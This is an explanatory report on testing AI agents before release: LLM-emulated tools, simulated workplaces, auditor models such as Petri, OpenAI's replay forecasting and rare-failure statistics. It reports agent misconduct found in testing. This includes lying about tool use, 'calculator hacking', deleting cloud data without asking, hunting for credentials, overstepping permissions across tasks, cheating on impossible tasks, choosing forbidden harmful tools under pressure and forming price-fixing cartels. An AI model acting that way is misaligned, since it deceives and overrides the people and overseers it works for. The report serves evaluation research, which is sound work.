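When the wider test goes badly, the evaluator should check which access the model used. If the assistant revealed the illness to another colleague, it used only access it will have at launch, so the same failure could happen then, although the rate may differ. If it emailed a client, the launch limit would stop that email, provided software enforces the limit and the model isn't merely told about it. The result still shows how much safety depends on the limit, and what could happen if a later feature removes it.

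Extra access also makes the test more dangerous, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it gave models real internet access. The wider test of the email assistant should use a mock mail server that cannot deliver anything to a real address.

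## Building mock tools and simulated workplaces

A mock mail server is easy to set up because engineers know how email behaves. A tool that exists only as a plan is harder to imitate. Suppose the wholesaler has only a one-page description of its planned payment tool. According to that page, the model will supply a supplier's name, an amount and an invoice number, and the tool will return a confirmation or an error. This description is enough for a first test if a second language model stands in for the tool.

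### Testing from a description

The test has five steps:

1. The evaluator gives the model the tool's description, some invoices and a task, as if the tool were working.
2. When the model calls the tool, software sends the call to a second model, the emulator.
3. The emulator reads the description and the run so far, then invents a reply, such as a confirmation number or "supplier not found".
4. The model reads the reply and chooses its next step, and this continues until it finishes or gives up.
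5. A third model, the judge, reads the whole run and looks for harm, such as a payment to the wrong firm.

In 2023 Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented this design as ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. GPT-4 drafted 144 test cases covering 311 tools, and people filtered and corrected them. In one case, a user asks an agent to let Alice into the house on Sunday, and the smart lock's tool can grant either temporary or permanent access. Seven of the 36 sets of tools, including one for traffic control, had no public interface.

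Human reviewers judged more than 85% of the emulations to be accurate and consistent, and more than 70% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be realistic and genuine. A later review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), gives ToolEmu's false-positive rate as 31.2%. Ruan and colleagues set up seven of the failures on a real computer terminal and reproduced six of them. Emulation took 15 minutes, while the real setup took eight hours.

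Those checks are encouraging but narrow. They started from failures that ToolEmu had flagged, so they can't measure how many it missed. With only seven rebuilt cases, the true share of reproducible failures could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. A terminal is also easier for a language model to imitate than a payment tool that nobody has built, because the model's training text contains many terminal sessions but none from the unbuilt tool.

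The judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the wholesaler's model pays the wrong firm in 2 of every 1,000 runs, and the judge catches both but also flags 2% of the harmless runs. About 20 of the 22 flagged runs will be false alarms, so someone has to read them all before reporting a failure rate.

### Keeping track of what changed

An emulator also has to keep track of the effects of each call. When the model pays an invoice, the emulator should lower the bank balance, mark the invoice as paid and add a line to the ledger. If the emulator does not mark the invoice as paid, the model may see that it is still open and pay it again. The judge would then record a double payment that the real tool might have prevented.

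*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that models often make this kind of mistake. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the system's new state. They almost always left the state alone when a call changed nothing, but when a call changed something, they got the new state exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases, although five of the seven wrote exactly the right reply 64% to 82% of the time. An agent reading those replies would have had no sign that the state was wrong.

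Exact matching is a strict standard because some values, such as the time of a call, can't be predicted without running the code. Extended reasoning might also have helped the models, which answered without it. But the models could read the tool's code, while an emulator of an unbuilt tool has only a description.

Several successors to ToolEmu therefore keep a separate record of the state. *Gecko* (2026) gives the simulating model the current task state with each call. *SynthTools* (2025) does something similar for tools that a model has invented, and uses a judge to remove error-prone descriptions. *GTM* (2025) trains a single model to imitate many tools. All three aim mainly to train or improve agents, so they offer little evidence about how well simulated tools reveal harmful behavior.

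Another solution is to use ordinary software to keep track of what has changed. For ClawsBench, the set of simulated office services described earlier, Li and colleagues wrote working imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services, each with its own database. They recorded requests and replies from real accounts, then checked that their versions returned the same fields and made the same changes. The comparison exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the imitations, which they fixed, and 65 quirks of the real services.

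Before each task, the software saves a copy of the database. Afterward, a program compares the two versions to see which emails the agent sent or which files it shared. Harmful actions can take the score as low as −1, completing the task safely earns up to 1, and doing nothing scores 0. Because no judge has to interpret the transcript, the same final state always gets the same score. However, some misconduct leaves no trace in a database, so an agent that reads a confidential file and does nothing with it may not be penalized.

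The wholesaler's engineers could write a similar database for the planned payment tool. They could check it against their own design, but they would have no real tool to compare it with.

### Tools and scenarios that a model writes

Building a workspace by hand takes time, and an evaluator may want thousands of scenarios. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 979 scenarios and 6,648 tools, with automatic checks and human review. The scenarios concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. The tools need little code because each one only checks its inputs and returns facts from a prepared list.

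Every scenario offers a safe tool and a harmful one that can complete the same task. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the model did nothing wrong. The model then receives increasingly urgent messages to finish the task. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

The benchmark measures how readily a model chooses a harmful tool when safe attempts keep failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score reached 79% under pressure. This score does not predict how often the model would choose the harmful tool in actual use, because a working safe tool would usually remove the reason to do so.

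A mock tool's name can affect a model's test results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had bland ones, although the warnings and the tools' effects were the same. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Product teams tend to choose bland names, so an evaluator who gives a mock tool a more alarming one may get a falsely reassuring result.

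Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model to improvise the scenario during the test. The evaluator gives the auditor a short instruction, such as to find out whether the model being tested will hide a mistake from its employer. The auditor then writes the system prompt, plays the user, invents tools and supplies their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

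Petri's auditor improvises, which makes it well suited to testing unbuilt features, but it can also invent implausible details. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. With this and better-written instructions, signs that Claude models had recognized a test fell by a median of 47%. The changes also placed temptations later in a run and surrounded them with routine material, and some models then missed them. A lower rate of bad behavior after such a change could just mean that fewer models noticed the opportunity.

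In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. An add-on called Dish runs the model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, with the product's own system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still makes up most of the tool results, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains, but it can no longer create tools. Dish therefore suits existing products, while plain Petri suits planned tools, though it can test them only in surroundings the auditor has invented. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* similarly recommends plain Petri for custom scenarios and Dish for agents already deployed.

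| Design | Where the tools come from | What tracks changes | Can it test an unbuilt tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | A written description | The emulator, sometimes with a separate record | Yes |
| Hand-built workspace | Engineers who copy a real service | A database | Yes, but with no real service to check it against |
| Safe and harmful tool | A model, before the test | A prepared list of facts | Yes, for one narrow choice |
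| Automated auditor | A model, during the test | The auditor | Yes |
| Auditor with a real scaffold | The existing product | Mostly the auditor | Not without adding the tool to the product |

### OpenAI's tool simulator

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic simulated tools can be when the simulator has good records. The experiment was part of OpenAI's work on forecasting a new model's behavior by replaying past conversations. It used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

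Coding agents are hard to replay. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files and services outside the conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead kept the beginning of each run, had GPT-5.5 continue it, and had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They gave the simulator four aids:

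- **The original run.** If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the recorded reply. It could adapt that reply for a similar call, and reproduce failures such as a brief service outage.
- **The code at that date.** The simulator had a copy of the files as they stood during the original run. It could execute commands that needed no outside connection and return the actual results.
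- **A database of past tool replies.** Calls and replies from other conversations showed the simulator what a typical answer looked like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator could look up what a service would probably have returned, without being able to change anything.

A judge, also GPT-5.4, saw the shared beginning of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation was produced without the aids, and in 49.5% when it was produced with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up.

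A convincing reply can still be wrong, as the errors in tracking state showed. A second comparison in the same work provides more direct support. When GPT-5.4 continued its own past runs with simulated tools, its rates of various kinds of misconduct were similar to those in the real runs.

The near-tie also depends on the judge. Williams and colleagues improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, but a stronger model might still spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The two continuations also came from different models, since GPT-5.4 produced the original runs, so the judge was comparing more than tool replies. The original run becomes less useful as the new model acts more differently from the old one, and a planned tool would make such differences more likely.

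### When a tool has no records

Three of the four aids (the original run, the code at that date and the past replies) are records of work in which the tools were already in use. The fourth needs a running service. A tool that has not been built yet has no records of use and no running service.

The wholesaler has records of the workplace around its planned tool, such as invoices, emails and a ledger, and can copy these into a test. It has no record of how the tool responds or what a model does after seeing those responses. Its position is closer to the 11.6% condition than to the 49.5% one, though those figures come from coding. A payment confirmation is much shorter than the output of a large program and should be easier to invent.

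Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how missing records reduce a mock tool's accuracy in *MCP-Persona*. They had language models write programs that imitated 14 tools from Lark, a workplace platform. They then took 50 real calls, half of which had succeeded and half failed, restored each call's original conditions, and replayed it. A version written from documentation alone agreed with the real tools about success or failure in 58% of cases, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. A version written with examples of real calls and replies agreed in 94% of cases.

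Documentation often leaves out restrictions and error handling, and the models had apparently invented rules to fill the gaps. A design document for an unbuilt tool probably has larger gaps, because engineers settle many details only while writing the code. Fifty calls to one platform are a small sample, but the difference is large.

An evaluator can begin with records from a similar tool. For example, the wholesaler's bank may already offer a transfer service with known delays and error messages. Some evidence suggests that a loose match is enough to make a test look realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests of whether a model would cheat on an impossible programming task, the rate at which a judge mistook the audit for real use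 rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Code less closely related to the task worked almost as well, although the auditor more often ignored it and wrote its own.

The wholesaler's mock has to work like the planned tool as well as look realistic. If the bank's service identifies suppliers by account number but the planned tool identifies them by name, a mock based on the bank's service would look convincing but miss the failure the wholesaler most needs to find, which is confusion between similar names.

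A prototype can supply records of the actual tool before it has any users. Wang and colleagues created their own records using test accounts on the real services. People wrote valid calls, and a model produced invalid versions with missing fields, impossible values or contradictory settings. The researchers then ran both kinds and saved the replies. The wholesaler's engineers could do the same with an early version of the tool connected to a fake bank. They could also test the model directly on the prototype and use the simulated copy only for experiments that need thousands of runs.

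A company can let a few employees use the feature under tight limits to see how it behaves during a normal working day, which engineers' deliberate calls don't show. OpenAI collected 120,000 runs from its own staff, but a wholesaler with three clerks might collect 300 in a month, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Clerks may also check a new product more closely than they will later, and none of them is likely to send a fraudulent invoice. The trial should come after the tests on mocks because its payments are real.

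### How mocks mislead

A flawed mock can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behavior than less realistic ones that test similar risks. This suggests that crude mocks tend to understate danger, but the benchmarks may also differ in their tasks and scoring.

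*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared simulated and real tools by giving four OpenAI models 320 pairs of matching tasks. The rate at which models pretended to have used a tool differed between the two settings by 2.2 percentage points overall and by 8.8 points for GPT-4.1. But a model that only pretends to call a tool never sees a reply, so this behavior depends little on the quality of the mock. The small overall difference therefore does not show that simulated tools are good enough for testing harmful actions.

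Mock data is often too tidy. A model asked to invent 50 suppliers will probably give them 50 distinct names, but a real list may contain two branches of one firm and a misspelled duplicate. When Kissane and colleagues examined how a judge recognized audits, one recurring clue was that they looked "too clean". This clue was much less common when the audits used real code and prompts. ClawsBench mixes the items that matter for a task with irrelevant filler.

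The tidiness of mock data also affects what an evaluator can conclude from a failure rate. A good mock can show how often the model fails when two suppliers have similar names, but its builder decides how often such names come up. The wholesaler still has to count similar names in its own records before it can forecast how many payments will go to the wrong supplier.

Many mocks also have tools that always work. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct, which is one reason they let the simulator copy failures from the original run. In PropensityBench, by contrast, the safe tool never works. A more useful test for the wholesaler would make the tool fail occasionally and in different ways. For example, the bank could complete a payment but the reply could time out. The mock has to record that payment, or a second attempt will look harmless even though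 it paid the supplier twice.

Most simulated workplaces start afresh with each task, so consequences never build up. ClawsBench's resets make runs comparable, but they erase the effects of earlier mistakes. In a real office, an overpayment in the first week could leave too little money for wages in the third, and the model might then delay other bills or hide the shortage. Such chains of events can occur in Andon Labs' simulated businesses, in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels, because one run covers many business decisions. The wholesaler could run its mock for a simulated month without resetting it, with suppliers who complain about missing payments and a bank balance that can run out. Small errors in the simulation would also accumulate, so the wholesaler should keep the balance and the ledger in a database instead of relying on an emulator to track them.

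## Forecasting a release by replaying past conversations

The builder of a mock workplace chooses the situations the model will face, but a company whose product already has users can take real situations from its records. In deployment simulation, evaluators have an unreleased model reply to messages from past conversations and use its replies to forecast how it will behave after release. Williams and colleagues developed their version at OpenAI. Apart from the experiment with simulated coding tools described earlier, they tested it mainly on ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

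### How the replay works

1. **Sample prefixes.** The evaluators pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which is the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. **Generate new replies.** The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setup as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
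4. **Freeze the graders.** The evaluators add any new kinds to their list. For each kind, they fix the instructions of a grader, a model that decides whether a reply shows the behavior.
5. **Forecast.** The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behavior.
6. **Check.** After release, the same graders read live conversations with the new model, and the evaluators compare the results with the forecasts.

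Freezing the graders stops the evaluators from redefining a behavior once they have seen how the forecast turned out.

The old conversations show how often each situation comes up, P(s | c) in the earlier notation, and the new replies show what the model does in each one, p(m, c, s). The replay can therefore reveal a behavior that no earlier model had, as long as the situations that prompt it were already common.

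Each replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

### Measuring a forecast's error

Most of the behaviors are rare, so a forecast can be off by a tiny fraction of a percentage point and still be several times too low. Williams and colleagues therefore measure how many times too high or too low it is:

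symmetric multiplicative error = the larger of forecast ÷ actual and actual ÷ forecast

For GPT-5.4, the forecast for hateful content was 25.1 flagged replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 39.0. The error is 39.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 1.55. A forecast of 60.6 would have been too high by the same factor, and a perfect forecast would have an error of 1.

When a grader flags K of N replies, the researchers use (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1) as the rate, because a count of zero would otherwise make the ratio infinite. Zero flags in 100,000 replies gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

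OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### What the forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 supplied the first conversations to replay, so the study made forecasts only for the other three. The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehavior, ranging from sexual content to lying about tools. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex and from OpenAI's service for developers.

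The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each behavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether the behavior would become more or less common 84% of the time. The challenging prompts covered only disallowed content. On that subset, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

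Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the replay would score nine out of ten and the prompts seven. The replay does better partly because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of prompts, which newer models may all pass.

Forecasts of exact rates were less consistent. The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

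| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
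| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

### The hypothesis that failed

Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that the replay would forecast rates better than assuming no change, but the results did not support it. Although the replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as support).

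That score was not the multiplicative error. It measured how surprising the actual counts were, given the forecast:

score = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *q* is the actual rate, and a lower score is better. The formula gives common behaviors more weight, so a few of them decided the result. The replay would have come out ahead on average if fabricated facts were left out, but much further behind if the average excluded lying about tools, where the replay did best.

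The researchers point out that a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But before a release, an evaluator has only the forecasts and can't know which rates will change that much. In eight categories, the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The actual rate moved in the forecast direction in five of the eight. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), replay forecast a clear improvement, but the behavior became more common.

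Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published forecasts were therefore made after the release but without knowledge of the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13), but the April forecasts did (p = 0.006). That advantage shrank (p = 0.047) when the researchers corrected errors they had found after seeing the results.

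### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, and their automated audit found the behavior, so a replay before release would probably have caught it. The older conversations contained the kinds of question that prompted calculator hacking, but no examples of it that the audit could have drawn on.

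This is the study's only example of the audit finding something new, and the behavior was fairly common. The researchers audited live GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. They conclude that none occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000. This assumes that the audit catches every behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success is weak evidence for that assumption.

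The researchers found the behavior but could not accurately forecast its rate. From the replay, they forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. Instead, it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, then replayed those with GPT-5.4 as well. In their notation, r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) is its actual rate in use. The forecast's error is then a product of two ratios:

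r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first bracket changes only the prefixes, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares the same model's simulated and live behavior on the same kind of conversation, so it measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out. If old conversations double a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

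The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the live system's, and they say they have since fixed this. These results are encouraging for a company replacing a model in an otherwise unchanged chat product, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

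Developers can also measure how much of the error comes from the environment before a release, by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its live record. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental" because GPT-5.4's simulated and live rates differed, sometimes significantly.

An evaluator might try to correct for such a gap using the simulation's error on an earlier model, but this would not have reliably improved the forecasts. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment 37.6 times per 100,000 replies, about two-thirds of its live rate of 56.0. Assuming the same proportional error for GPT-5.4 would raise its harassment forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But of the nine forecasts for disallowed content that also had challenging prompts, the same correction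 would have improved only four, made three worse and left two about the same.

Comparing two models in the same simulation is safer than forecasting either one's exact rate, since some of the bias affects both. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. The bias may not always be the same for both models. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

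Conversations also change from week to week. For a typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think more recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Replay without private data

Only the developer has access to a product's private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

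That is a good result for conversations two or three years old, many of them trivial. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader judge whether the model meant to deceive. In their analysis, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviors only from 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

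WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors in these categories about 37 times those in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, which covers the same six categories and two others, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. Still, they also found a significant gap with a second measure, and a gap in these categories is to be expected because WildChat contains little tool use.

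Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehavior. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, the two rankings were almost identical. Petri is designed to draw out serious misconduct, whereas most WildChat conversations are everyday ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because everyday faults predict serious ones or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults.

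### A feature with no past conversations

All these forecasts concern a new model in a familiar product. Suppose instead that the wholesaler replays a year of supplier chats to find out what will happen when its model gets the payment tool. In those chats, the suppliers had no reason to ask a chatbot to pay them, and no payment timed out mid-conversation. For the situations that matter most, P(s | c) is zero or close to it, so replaying ten times as many chats would not help.

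Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances". The finding that old conversations caused only modest errors comes from successive updates to one chat product, so it can't be carried over to a launch that changes what the product does.

A replay can even look accurate overall while missing the new feature's problems. If a share *f* of messages after launch use the feature, then:

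overall rate = (1 − f) × rate in old uses + f × rate in new uses

Suppose 2% of messages use a new feature, and a behavior occurs 10 times per 100,000 messages in old uses but 1,000 times per 100,000 in new ones. The overall rate will be about 30 per 100,000. A perfect replay of old conversations would forecast 10, which is too low by a factor of about 3, a typical error for the GPT-5.4 forecasts. For messages that use the feature, the forecast would be 100 times too low.

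OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026 with dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle ongoing work across email, Slack and other services. The company reran existing tests in the new scaffold and with simulated time budgets of up to a year, and wrote new tests for long-running work. None of the tests it reports used old conversations to forecast the agents' behavior.

In one of the new tests, the agent completed a first task, several related tasks and a final task, while what it was allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. Replaying one reply from a short chat could not have shown this increase.

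### Possible repairs

The easiest fix is to add the new tool to old conversations. The wholesaler would put the payment tool's description in the model's instructions, connect a mock version, and replay the supplier chats. It could then check whether the model ever pays an invoice when a supplier has asked only about the due date. Replaying the same chats without the tool would show which changes the tool caused. Some chats would need editing first, because the model may not use the tool if the chat contains its earlier statement that it can't make payments.

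The WildChat replay is a partial test of this idea. The conversations came from a public dataset with little tool use, but GPT-5.1 must have had its browser tool during the replay, since calculator hacking requires one. Calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use, so old requests can reveal misuse of a tool they never mention. But the large errors in the agent-related categories suggest this doesn't work for every behavior. Nobody appears to have published a test of the repair on an actual feature launch.

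Evaluators could also look for users who asked for the feature before it existed, though this too is untested. A few suppliers probably told the chatbot to pay the bill, and the new model could answer those messages with the payment tool available. Such users may be unusually impatient or testing the chatbot's limits, so their requests would be more useful for finding failures than for estimating rates.

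Giving more weight to the most relevant old conversations can't make up for situations missing from the sample. The correct weight for a situation is its frequency after launch divided by its frequency in the sample, which is undefined when the sample frequency is zero. OpenAI suggests using the most recent data to cope with changes in how people use a product. That helps when use changes gradually, but even the latest conversations won't include a feature that hasn't launched.

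Traffic from trial users does contain the feature. If the wholesaler has its clerks try out the payment tool before launch, as suggested earlier, it can replay their sessions whenever it changes the model or the instructions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed prefixes from employees' coding sessions, some of them with an early version of GPT-5.5. But the coding agent was already in use, so this tested a new model more than a new feature. OpenAI also warns that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use the agent differently. For dots, OpenAI replayed 5,000 requests from employee traffic, but only to measure how often a safeguard blocked them.

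Trials can also reveal failures to turn into tests. After incidents with a model built for long-running work, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong. The company reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behavior in actual use.

A company could check most of these repairs against a launch that has already happened. OpenAI, for example, could take conversations from the months before ChatGPT gained one of its current tools, replay them with the tool added, forecast how often the model would misuse it, and compare the forecast with the misuse users experienced after launch. Until someone publishes such a comparison, replays with a new tool added can find failures, but their estimates of how often those failures will happen are guesses.

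## Extrapolating to scales and settings that cannot be tested

A model that never fails in testing can still fail many times in deployment. If a model fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which explains the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of runs. Suppose the wholesaler's model makes 3,000 test payments and none goes to the wrong firm. Its error rate is then below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 wrong payments in 10 million.

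Even very large tests can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million runs, and ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take 30 million runs without a failure. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of a million past conversations would probably miss such a failure.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice every failure. With perfect detection, OpenAI's clean audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 replies would have put an upper limit of about 0.4 per 100,000 on the rate of any one new kind of misbehavior. The limit given earlier, about 3 per 100,000, is roughly seven times as high because Williams and colleagues allowed for missed cases and for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior at once.

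Testing a model once on each of many requests can miss failures that appear only when it answers the same request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most probable reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 varied replies to each request, Llama had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

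Some of that increase may come from errors by the judge model that scored the replies. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A query that produces no failure in a test may still come close to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this closeness to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to show directly:

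1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behavior. This takes either many replies or a calculation of how probable one particular bad reply is.
2. Turn p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the share of queries that score at least that high: log(share) = aψ + b.
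4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries: Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a. Because a is negative, this score rises with n. (The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed.)
5. Turn the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, which appears as a straight line on this scale.

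Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries, whose ten highest scores run from the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000:

| Riskiest query among | Chance that one reply fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The chances, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78, so the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. A test that drew one reply per query would almost certainly have found nothing. The forecast is sensitive to the rate at which the exponent shrinks. If it shrank by a quarter instead of a third at each step after the test, the chance in the last row would be 1 in 180.

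Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about chemistry and biology, using Claude models from 2024. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 6 means a typical forecast was six times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Test queries | Queries forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
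|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set risk | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19 | 330 |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it understated the risk less often.

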